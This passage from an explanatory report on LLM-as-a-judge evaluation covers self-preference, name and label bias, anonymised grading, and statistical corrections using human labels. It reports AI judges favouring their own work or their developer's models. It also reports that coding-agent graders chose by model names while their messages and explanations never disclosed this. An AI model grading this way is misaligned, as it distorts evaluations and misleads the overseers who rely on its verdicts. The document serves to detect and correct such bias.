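In the blind part of the experiment, each of the ten models graded all 300 selections three times without being told who had made them. They rated each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on each other) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling).

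Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average grades than the others' selections. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave its own an average of 4.88 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Two judges, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B, graded their own selections clearly lower than the rest.

To separate self-preference from quality, the team fitted this model:

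score = baseline + self-preference + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect

The self-preference term applies only when a judge grades its own selection. The judge effect accounts for how harsh or lenient each judge is, the selector effect for models that generally choose well or badly, and the selection effect for particularly good or bad selections. With all ten judges, self-preference was +0.181 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was +0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

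### Was it right to exclude two judges?

The team excluded these two because they barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, each gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time.

Llama and Mistral could raise the estimate so much, even though neither graded its own selections very differently from the rest (the gaps were +0.04 and −0.08), because the statistical model also adjusts for quality. Suppose other judges grade Mistral's selections a point below average. Mistral gives almost everything about 6, including its own selections, so the model treats the point it didn't deduct as self-preference, when Mistral would be overrating every weak selection, whoever made it. The judge that tosses a coin has the same problem, so there is a good case for leaving such judges out.

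However, the +0.003 depends on that decision, and the team don't say whether they chose the criterion before seeing the results. They also ran a check that kept all ten judges and let each have its own degree of self-preference. The average was still +0.181, but the interval widened to −0.08 to +0.44, which is compatible with either no average bias or a sizeable one. The judges differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The experiment therefore found no clear bias across judges in general, but any particular judge may still be biased.

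### Does this hold for ordinary text?

Picking sentences from a list is an unusual task. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with ordinary answers. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answers.

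Guessing is unlikely to explain this. A judge that guesses ranks every answer near the middle on average, so it overrates its own answers if they are weak and underrates them if they are strong. But the judges with strong answers also overrated them.

The two studies are compatible if writing style causes most of the bias, because the selections in the KAIST study didn't carry the judge's own style. Chae and colleagues argue that their result counts against familiarity as the cause, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But a model that picks a sentence from a list hasn't written it, and the sentence may be no more predictable to the model than the ones it left out. The study didn't measure perplexity, so it is a weak test of familiarity.

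Shared beliefs could also explain the medical result. A judge that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it in its own answer and then grade that answer as correct. Rewriting the answer or hiding its author wouldn't help. Doctors would have to check whether the drug is the best treatment.

### "Your own" or "another model's"

Panickssery and colleagues labelled summaries with their source. On one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the labels were swapped. The labels had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

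Chae and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in the second part of their experiment. For each judge, they paired selections of its own with selections by other models that it had graded almost the same in the blind part. The judge then graded each selection twice over, once with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and once with a prompt that attributed it to "another language model". This gives four combinations of true source and stated source. The average grades were:

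| | Judge told it is its own | Judge told it is another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Actually its own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Actually another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "your own" label raised grades by about 0.4 points. The increase ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality, and all ten judges gave higher grades under that label. The true source made almost no difference. This was expected because the team had matched the pairs on their blind grades, so it isn't further evidence against blind self-preference.

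Compared with their blind grades, six judges raised the grades of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised grades under their own label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered grades under another model's label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered grades under both labels. These patterns are less certain than the overall effect of the label, because the blind prompt had no sentence about the source, and adding any such sentence might change a grade.

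The label effect also appeared with longer text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. Calling a proposal the judge's own raised its overall grade by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale. As a share of the scale, that is roughly a third of the effect on the story selections. Grades for novelty and excitement also rose, but those for feasibility fell by 0.116 points. Perhaps the judges associate their own ideas with ambition, though the study didn't test that.

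This kind of shift matters whenever a judge can identify its own work, as when a coding agent reviews labelled answers that include its own. The experiment doesn't show how large the shift would be on questions with a definite right answer, where a label may have less influence.

### Model names and reputation

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used real model names instead. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then chose the best post for each title and graded every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no names attached, with the true names, and with two sets of false names.

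False names moved a model's share of the votes by up to 50 percentage points and its quality grades by up to 12. These are the shares of votes that two of the judges gave their own posts:

| Name on the post | Claude's votes for its own posts | Gemini's votes for its own posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini | 18.5% | 11.3% |

Both judges rated their own posts higher under Claude's name than under Gemini's, so they may simply be responding to what they associate with the names. Results from correctly labelled posts alone would suggest that Claude favours itself and Gemini dislikes its own work.

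The exact effect sizes are uncertain because there were only ten titles. The votes also depend on the names given to the competing posts. When Claude's post carried Gemini's name, ChatGPT's post carried Claude's, so Claude's post had both a worse label and a stronger-looking rival.

Labelling a post "Claude" can affect Claude's vote through both self-preference and the model's reputation, but ChatGPT's vote only through reputation. Comparing the two judges therefore gives a rough idea of how much each effect matters. When the true names appeared, the share of Claude's votes that went to its own posts rose by 13 points, and the share of ChatGPT's votes that went to those posts rose by 11. If reputation affected both judges equally, self-preference would account for only about two of Claude's 13 points.

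The phrase "your own" avoids this problem because it names no model whose reputation could influence the judge. However, the KAIST labels aren't a perfect comparison, because only one attributes the selection to a language model. A judge biased against AI output in general might grade the selection with that label more harshly.

Reputation may also explain why names had a different effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places. A judge may associate a rival's name with better answers than its own, or may fail to identify which name is its own. A developer who wants to measure self-preference should therefore use the label "your own", while one whose judge will see model names should test it with those names.

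## Anonymised grading

Anonymised grading withholds the author's identity from an AI judge, in case knowing it would change the grade. Universities often take the same precaution by having examiners mark scripts that carry a candidate number instead of a name. Many journals and conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested how much authors' names matter to human reviewers. They randomly divided a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and employers. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. They used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then looked at whether facts about the authors also predicted a favourable score from the other group.

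Among papers of the same measured quality, having an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 2.10. Having a famous author multiplied them by 1.63, and having one from a top university by 1.58. A paper with a 30% chance of a favourable score would therefore have a 47% chance if it had an author from one of those companies.

These estimates may be too high. The scores of two blinded reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality, and papers from large companies may have been better in ways it didn't reflect. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment at an orthopaedics journal that avoids this problem because all 119 reviewers read the same invented study. Only some saw the names of its supposed authors, two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and those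 reviewers were significantly more favourable.

### How to anonymise answers

A developer can prepare answers for an AI judge in six steps:

1. Remove every field that names the author, along with file names, folder names and metadata such as dates and model settings.
2. Give each answer a neutral code, such as K or T.
3. Draw new codes for each question, so that K stands for one model on the first question and perhaps another on the second.
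4. Shuffle the order of the answers, independently of the codes.
5. Delete self-identification from the text, such as "As a model trained by OpenAI".
6. Keep the key, which links codes to authors, where the judge can't read it, and open it only when grading has ended.

Metadata can influence a judge even if it doesn't name anyone. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were reversed. When Claude 3 Haiku compared pieces of creative writing, the difference was 71 points. A 1950 date may well mean that a factual answer is out of date, but it doesn't justify marking down a story.

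The codes used in place of names can also bias a judge. The judges in the same study tended to prefer answers labelled "Expert" to those labelled "Human", "Human" to "LLM", and "LLM" to "Unknown". "Expert 1" and "Baseline" are therefore poor codes, and even "Unknown" isn't neutral if only some of the answers are labelled that way.

Giving each model a new code for every question prevents the judge from associating a code with good or bad answers. If a judge grades a hundred questions in one conversation and K gives excellent answers to the first ten, the judge may grade K's later answers too generously. A judge may also favour one code over another. If it adds 0.2 points to anything called A, one model gets that bonus on every question with fixed codes, while new codes spread it about equally across the models. Individual grades still contain the error, as they do when a developer randomises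 the order of answers.

A search for company names will also find answers that legitimately discuss those companies, so the developer should delete only statements about who wrote the answer. If the judge is an agent that can open files, it can read a key stored in the same folder.

### Four names on one model's answers

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the author's name stays in the file being graded. Their graders were coding agents, language models that can open files and run commands. The two main ones were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.4. Each agent received a file of ten questions with four answers each, and had to save the best answer to every question in a new file.

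Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers. The team labelled the four answers to each question with the names Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, assigned at random each time, so an unbiased grader would choose each name 25% of the time. Each agent graded 2,500 sets of answers to chat requests and 2,500 sets of mathematical proofs.

The agents favoured the names of the two larger models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. On the proofs, Claude Code chose Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and GPT-4o 26%. That left about 37% for the two smaller models together, when chance would have given them 50%. Both agents also showed some preference for their own company's models over rivals of similar size:

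| | Chat requests | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, larger models | Prefers Claude 3 Opus | Prefers Claude 3 Opus |
| Claude Code, smaller models | Prefers Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prefers Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Codex, larger models | Prefers GPT-4o | No preference |
| Codex, smaller models | No preference | Prefers GPT-4o-mini |

An agent might choose its own company's model because it rates that model more capable. To check this, Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, in separate prompts, to predict how well each named model would do. On chat requests, both rated the other company's larger model higher, but as graders they chose their own company's model more often. On the proofs, Claude also rated Claude 3 Opus higher, so a difference in rated ability could explain the 37%.

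This suggests loyalty to the company, though the evidence is weaker for Codex, which showed no preference between the larger models on the proofs. A third agent, running Qwen3.6-Max, favoured the Anthropic names on both tasks although neither company had made it, so such a preference can have other causes. The cause hardly matters to a developer who wants a fair ranking, because the names would distort the results either way.

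The distortion would probably be smaller in an ordinary comparison. Four answers from the same model tend to be close in quality, which leaves more room for an irrelevant cue to decide the winner. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) used a similar design with pairs of summaries written by one language model, labelling one summary as a language model's and the other as "TradML". It reports that, compared with blind judging, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the verdicts of five open models towards the favoured label.

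Another model read the messages that the three agents wrote for the user in 1,500 runs, but not their private reasoning. It found no message that mentioned possible label bias or gave a model's name as a reason for a choice. In one closing message, Claude Code listed the four models as the sources of the proofs, so it had seen the names. Marioriyad and colleagues likewise found that their judges' explanations almost never mentioned the source labels. A developer therefore can't rule out label bias by reading a judge's explanations, and has to swap or remove the labels and see whether the verdicts change.

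### Telling the grader to ignore the name

A developer might leave the names in the file and ask the grader to be fair. Betley and colleagues tried two versions of this instruction on the chat requests. In the soft version, they told the agent to "load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". In the strict version, they told it to load only the question and answer columns.

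| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness instruction | Biased | Biased |
| Soft instruction | Unbiased | Biased |
| Strict instruction | Unbiased | Unbiased |

The soft instruction lets the agent decide which columns are appropriate, while the strict one hides the names if the agent complies. Deleting the name column beforehand is safer still, because it works whether or not the agent complies.

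Asking a model to disregard what it has already read can even backfire. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5 7B for yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each response with the model's response when the prompt left out the person's race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two, in log-odds of a yes:

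| What the prompt did | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave race and gender, with no further instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Told the model not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Told it to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Told it to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Added a redacted copy and told it to use only that | 7.25 | 3.81 |

All four interventions moved the responses further from the truly blind ones. They reduced some of the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people with each of the first three instructions. Part of the extra distance came from a general shift towards yes or no. In grading, a shift like that would change every model's pass rate but not necessarily the ranking. The figures also overstate the practical effect if a model was already nearly certain, because a large change in log-odds may then leave its answer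 the same.

These were decisions about people, not grades for answers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to grading. But the last row suggests that a redacted copy doesn't blind a judge that has already read the original, so the copy has to go into a fresh conversation.

The model being blinded also shouldn't redact its own prompts without a check. Christian and Mazor let models redact prompts and send them to fresh copies of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either outright in its redacted prompts, but about a third of them still contained gendered pronouns.

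### Named and anonymised scores for merchant risk

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much anonymising changes the scores a judge gives its own work. The team, at the payments company Visa, had five models explain why some kinds of merchant, from grocery stores to betting shops, are riskier than others. Each model then scored all five explanations out of 10, once with the names of the models that wrote them and once with the codes "Expert 1" to "Expert 5".

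They defined a model's self-evaluation bias as the score it gave its own explanation minus the average score from the other four judges:

| Judge | With names | With codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 |

Removing names shrank the bias for every judge, by 25.8% on average, and never reversed it. The measure also counts a judge's general leniency or strictness, which removing names can't be expected to change, so the drop doesn't show that names cause about a quarter of self-preference. A judge that gives everybody half a point too much will appear to favour itself by half a point. Wang and colleagues note that Gemini and Grok were generous to several other models too. Claude scored itself 0.31 below the other judges' average, but it also scored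 GPT-5.1 0.33 below, so it was apparently just strict.

GPT-5.1 was always coded as Expert 1 and Perplexity Sonar as Expert 5, so any effect of the code, or of the order in which the prompt listed the explanations, always fell on the same model. The label "Expert" was also a problem because it raised grades in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues. Using new codes and a new order for each run would have separated these effects from differences between the models.

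The smallest changes in the table, such as GPT-5.1's from −0.33 to −0.30, may be noise. Wang and colleagues describe each score as the average of ten independent runs, but they prompt the judge to carry out all ten runs itself and report the average and spread. A language model can write "9.02 ± 0.12" without having graded anything ten times. The reported spreads are therefore a poor guide to how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the experiment.

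Twenty-six people from the payments industry also scored the explanations without knowing which model wrote them. The AI judges' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than these experts' scores when the judges saw model names, and 0.43 higher when they saw codes. Gemini gave its own explanation 9.34 with names and 9.16 with codes, while the experts gave it 8.20. Anonymising therefore removed less than a fifth of the gap between Gemini and the experts, and a developer would need the experts' scores to correct the rest.

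### What the judge can still see

Suppose that the prompt in the running example named the authors, and the developer now removes the names and runs the judge again:

| Bad answers the judge accepts | Names shown | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the judge's own model | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Written by other models | 10 of 60 (17%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The names account for four of the 20 wrong acceptances. If the judge accepted its own model's bad answers at the same rate as other bad answers, it would accept about seven of the 40, which leaves nine wrong acceptances unexplained.

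One possible reason is that the judge responds to its own style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, asked five models to pick out their own answers from unlabelled pairs. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, the judge was much more likely to prefer its own if it recognised it (a correlation of 0.63). Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a scientific paper either. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for people with at least 100 earlier publications, which is far less text than a widely used language model has produced.

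Cleaning up the wording might not be enough to hide who wrote a text, since the content can also reveal the author. In the KAIST experiment, the choice of sentences often did this.

Anonymising also leaves the length and order of the answers unchanged. A model that writes long answers will still benefit if the judge favours them, and order may still decide close verdicts.

Finally, the judge may share a model's factual errors, in which case it will accept them just as readily when the answer is anonymous. The nine unexplained acceptances could have any of these causes. The developer could start by checking whether those answers are unusually long and whether a judge model from another company also accepts them.

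### Rewriting the answers

Because a judge may recognise its own style, Mahbub and Feng tried disguising it. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their choices. Each then judged its own answers against the others'. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest, gave itself a win rate of 73% when the correct figure was 66%.

The smallest edit used to disguise a judge's own answer replaced two words with synonyms chosen by another model. This made the judges less likely to recognise their answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. To check whether the edits had simply made the answers worse, the team showed the same edited answers to judges that hadn't written them. Those judges' verdicts changed much less, and people who compared 500 original and edited answers rated them equal in quality. The synonyms therefore reduced self-preference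 but didn't eliminate it.

A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng asked each judge to rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own words, so that both answers would have the same style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and showed a stronger preference for their own wrong answers. They argue that, without style as a guide, each judge picked the answer it agreed with, which was usually the one it had originally chosen. The rewriting may also have weakened the rival's argument, because the judge rewriting it had chosen a different answer.

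Any paraphrase can change what the judge is supposed to grade. It may correct a mistake, add one, or drop a qualification such as "in most adults". If clarity or elegance is part of the grade, rewriting removes some of what the judge should assess. Rewritten programs are easier to check because a developer can run them. When Mahbub and Feng changed the style of some code, they checked that each new version gave the same results as the original on every test case. The judges then recognised the code less often and judged it more accurately.

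A developer who wants to anonymise prose by editing it should use a model that is neither the judge nor a contestant, make the same kind of edit to every answer, and have people check a sample for changes in meaning. Editing only the judge's own answers, as in the synonym test, is fine for an experiment, but in a real comparison any damage from the edits would affect only one contestant. Choosing a judge that isn't competing is usually simpler, though that judge may still favour models from its own family.

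### Is the author's record useful evidence?

One objection to anonymised grading is that it discards useful information. If a model has nearly always been right, that is a reason to trust its next answer, especially when the judge can't check it. Double-blind peer review has drawn a similar objection. Tomkins and colleagues note that the American Economic Association decided in 2011 to end double-blind review partly because it left reviewers with less information, for example about authors' conflicts of interest.

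The objection is correct for individual answers. The judge in the running example accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Suppose it grades 100 answers from a model whose answers are good 90% of the time. It will reject nine of the 90 good answers and seven of the ten bad ones, so an answer it rejects is still more likely to be good than bad. A judge given the model's record would maximise its accuracy by accepting everything, and would be right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the blind judge.

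But that judge can no longer measure the model. Suppose the developer releases a new version whose answers are good only 80% of the time, and the judge still relies on the old record:

| | True pass rate | Score from the blind judge | Score from the judge that uses the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 84% | 100% |
| New version | 80% | 78% | 100% |

The blind judge's scores aren't exact, but they fall when the model gets worse. The other judge's score stays at 100% because it is based on the model's record, not its new answers. Using an author's record to measure that author is circular, and it puts a new model with no record at a disadvantage. For the same reason, Tomkins and colleagues used only the blinded reviewers' scores to measure a paper's quality. Including the other reviewers' scores would have counted some of the influence of the authors' names as quality.

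An author's track record is useful when the aim isn't to measure the author. A doctor deciding whether to act on one answer from a medical chatbot should consider how often that chatbot has been right. The judge can still grade the answer blind, and the doctor can consider that grade alongside the record. The record should come from blind grades or known correct answers, because grades given with the author's name visible would carry their bias into the new decision.

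## Correcting a reported score with human labels

Hiding the author's name or improving the prompt can prevent some of a judge's mistakes, but not all. A developer can also correct the final score by using human labels to estimate how far the judge's pass rate is from the one people would have given.

Suppose the judge from the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, grades 5,000 answers from a new model and accepts 66% of them. The developer draws another 200 of the model's answers at random, and both people and the judge grade them:

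| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Humans reject | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

### Why high agreement isn't enough

The judge agrees with the humans on 164 of these answers, or 82%. But it wrongly accepts 24 and wrongly rejects only 12, so its verdicts give a pass rate of 66%, compared with 60% from the human labels. Having the judge grade more answers doesn't remove this bias. With 5,000 verdicts, the usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate is 1.3 points, and a reported score of 66% ± 1.3 would exclude the true figure.

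This judge overrates models with a true pass rate below 75% and underrates those above it. At exactly 75%, it wrongly accepts 7.5 answers in 100 and wrongly rejects another 7.5, so the mistakes cancel out.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that high agreement with human labels does not guarantee accurate scores or rankings. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of answers and all its mistakes go in the same direction, the pass rate is off by 10 percentage points. It could be 10 points too high for one model and 10 too low for another, so the ranking is certain only if the models' true pass rates differ by more than 20 points.

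That is the worst case, but a judge can also reverse a ranking in more ordinary cases. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets five more right and B gets ten more. The judge gives A 95 points and B 90, because it marks a model down wherever the model is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 70B is right on 79% of the questions, but using its answers as the key greatly changed the ranking of the top ten models.

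### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the raw pass rate to the true one. As the discussion of Youden's J showed, this judge gives a model with a true pass rate of x a raw pass rate of 0.90x + 0.30(1 − x). For any judge, collecting the terms with x gives:

raw = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × x

Solving for x gives the correction:

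x = (raw + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new model, this is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36/0.60 = 0.60. The numerator subtracts the 30% of answers that the judge would accept even if every answer were bad, and the denominator is J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges and extend it to judges that choose among several grades, by estimating how often each true grade receives each judge grade. In one simulation, a judge gave 1,000 papers one of six grades and overused the middle ones. It gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when only 250 deserved it. The correction reduced this to about 265, but the corrected count had a standard error of 11.8 papers, compared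 with 2.4 for the raw count.

The pass/fail correction also makes the result noisier. Its error comes from the raw pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, each of which the developer has to estimate from a sample. Lee and colleagues combine them in this formula:

variance = [raw(1 − raw)/5,000 + x² × sens(1 − sens)/120 + (1 − x)² × spec(1 − spec)/80] / J²

With the numbers above, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00004, 0.00027 and 0.00042. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0020, so the standard error is 0.045 and the 95% margin is 8.9 points. Nearly all of this margin comes from the 200 labels. Even with an unlimited number of judge verdicts, it would still be 8.6 points.

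Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples. They simulated a judge with the same error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labels in each run, and did 10,000 runs for each of 21 true pass rates. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. At all but a few pass rates, intervals around the raw score almost never contained it.

### Prediction-powered inference

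A simpler correction uses the fact that the judge was six points more generous than the humans on the 200 labelled answers. The developer can subtract those six points from the judge's score on the 5,000:

corrected = 66% + (60% − 66%) = 60%

Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score over the large set and adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) in the labelled set. If people give 0.4 points less than the judge on average, the developer subtracts 0.4. The method doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it works for numerical grades. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label single documents but the score is calculated for the whole query.

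The error has two sources here, the judge's average and the average difference. The human-judge difference is 0 on 164 answers, −1 on 24 and +1 on 12, so its variance is 36/200 − 0.06² = 0.176. This gives:

variance = 0.66 × 0.34/5,000 + 0.176/200 = 0.00093

The 95% margin is 6.0 points, about a third less than for Rogan-Gladen.

### Why a correction can be less precise than the labels alone

The developer could also ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Humans accepted 120 of 200 randomly chosen answers, which gives a pass rate of 60% with a margin of 6.8 points. The Rogan-Gladen margin is wider, even though that method uses the same labels plus 5,000 verdicts from the judge.

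This happens because Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates. It doesn't directly use the fact that humans accepted 60% of a random sample, which is good evidence about the model. The algebra makes this clearer. When the labels are a random sample of the model's answers, all three estimates have the same form:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + w × (judge's pass rate on the 5,000 − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

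The term in brackets shows whether the judge rates the labelled answers unusually high or low, and w is how much the developer adjusts for that. The value of w is 0 when using the human labels alone, 1 in prediction-powered inference, and 1/J in Rogan-Gladen, which is 1.67 here.

Suppose the 200 answers happen to be slightly better than usual, so that humans accept 63% and the judge accepts 68%. Since the judge accepts only 66% of the 5,000, prediction-powered inference lowers the estimate from 63% to 61%, and Rogan-Gladen lowers it to about 59.7%. The latter method assumes that the judge's acceptance rate is two points higher on the sample entirely because the sample contains more good answers. Some of that difference may be luck in which answers the judge got wrong, so Rogan-Gladen tends to adjust too much.

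The best value of w depends on how well the judge's verdict predicts whether an answer is good. Of the answers the judge accepts, 82% are good (108 of 132), and of those it rejects, 18% are (12 of 68). An accepted answer is therefore 64 percentage points more likely to be good than a rejected one. The best w is 0.62, slightly below 0.64, because the judge's pass rate on the 5,000 is also an estimate. Statisticians call this tuned version PPI++.

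These are the 95% margins for the new model and for a better one that passes 90% of the time, with 200 random labels each:

| Method | Model with a true rate of 60% | Model with a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.9 | 7.6 |

For the better model, even untuned prediction-powered inference is less precise than the labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples with an imperfect judge, the tuned version is more precise than the untuned one, which is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. The differences are largest for weak judges. In the paper's simulations of a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

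They also compared the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each pair of models, they used 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labels. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 35 to 44 with the untuned one. With Rogan-Gladen it was 76 to 96 points wide, and a 96-point interval gives almost no information about a win rate.

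However, with 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the human votes alone would apparently have done at least as well as any of these methods. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The guarantee that tuning never makes the estimate less precise than the labels alone also holds only for large samples.

Lee and colleagues found that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for Rogan-Gladen to beat human labels alone, even when the true pass rate is 50% and the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was.

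### Choosing which answers to label

Lee and colleagues narrow the Rogan-Gladen interval by choosing how many good and bad answers go into the calibration set. After a pilot with about ten of each, they set the ratio of bad to good answers at roughly:

(1/raw − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the model with a true rate of 90%, the judge's raw score is 84% and the ratio is 0.33, which means labelling 50 bad answers and 150 good ones. This gives a margin of 7.7 points, compared with 9.1 for 100 of each. But a random sample of 200, with about 20 bad answers and 180 good ones, would have given about the same margin (7.6 points), and estimating the rate from its human labels alone would have reduced the margin to 4.2 points.

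The developer also doesn't know which answers are good until someone has labelled them, so the rule is most useful for building a calibration set from questions with known answers. Such a set can't be used to estimate the model's human pass rate, because the developer chose the proportion of good answers.

### How many labels a judge can save

Using the judge with the tuned method cuts the margin from 6.8 to 5.4 points. To get the same precision from human labels alone, the developer would need about 318 of them instead of 200. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this saving. For pass/fail scores, with randomly chosen labels and no use of what the questions are about, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than:

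1 / (1 − r²)

r is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, the phi coefficient from earlier. For the new model r is 0.62, so the limit is 1.63. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, 200 human labels can give at most the precision of about 325 human labels used alone.

The main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with humans is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own pass rate, r² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, even when agreement is high.

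Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the humans on 95. The judge saves the most labels if it rejects all five bad answers and also five good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, so a rejection doesn't establish that an answer is bad, and the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.9. A judge that accepted every answer would also agree with the humans on 95 but would save no labels.

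The condition doesn't hold for the model with a 60% pass rate, since the judge's agreement of 82% is higher. Agreement above the pass rate doesn't guarantee a large saving, and here the saving is still below a factor of two. For the model with a 90% pass rate, agreement is 88%, so the condition holds, and the saving is at most a factor of 1.32.

The theorem also shows when Rogan-Gladen is a poor choice. If the items to label are chosen at random, Rogan-Gladen is more precise than the labels alone only if r² is above one half. Under Dorner and colleagues' condition, r² can't be above one half, so Rogan-Gladen can't be more precise than the labels alone.

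Grading is often much easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reference answer. The theorem's limit rises as the judge makes fewer mistakes relative to the model, and it is four if the judge makes half as many. If the true pass rate is 50% and the judge's two error rates are equal, the judge would need to agree with people about 97% of the time for each human label to be worth ten labels used without the judge.

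Large savings were rare. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit on the savings factor for several judges on MMLU and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The limit came close to two for some models on MT-Bench but exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts increased the savings. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was better than the judge.

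### Reusing labels from an older model

All the margins so far assume that the labels are a random sample of the new model's answers. A developer may want to reuse old labels instead. Take the original calibration set, in which humans accepted 100 of 200 answers and the judge accepted 120, and apply it to the two newer models:

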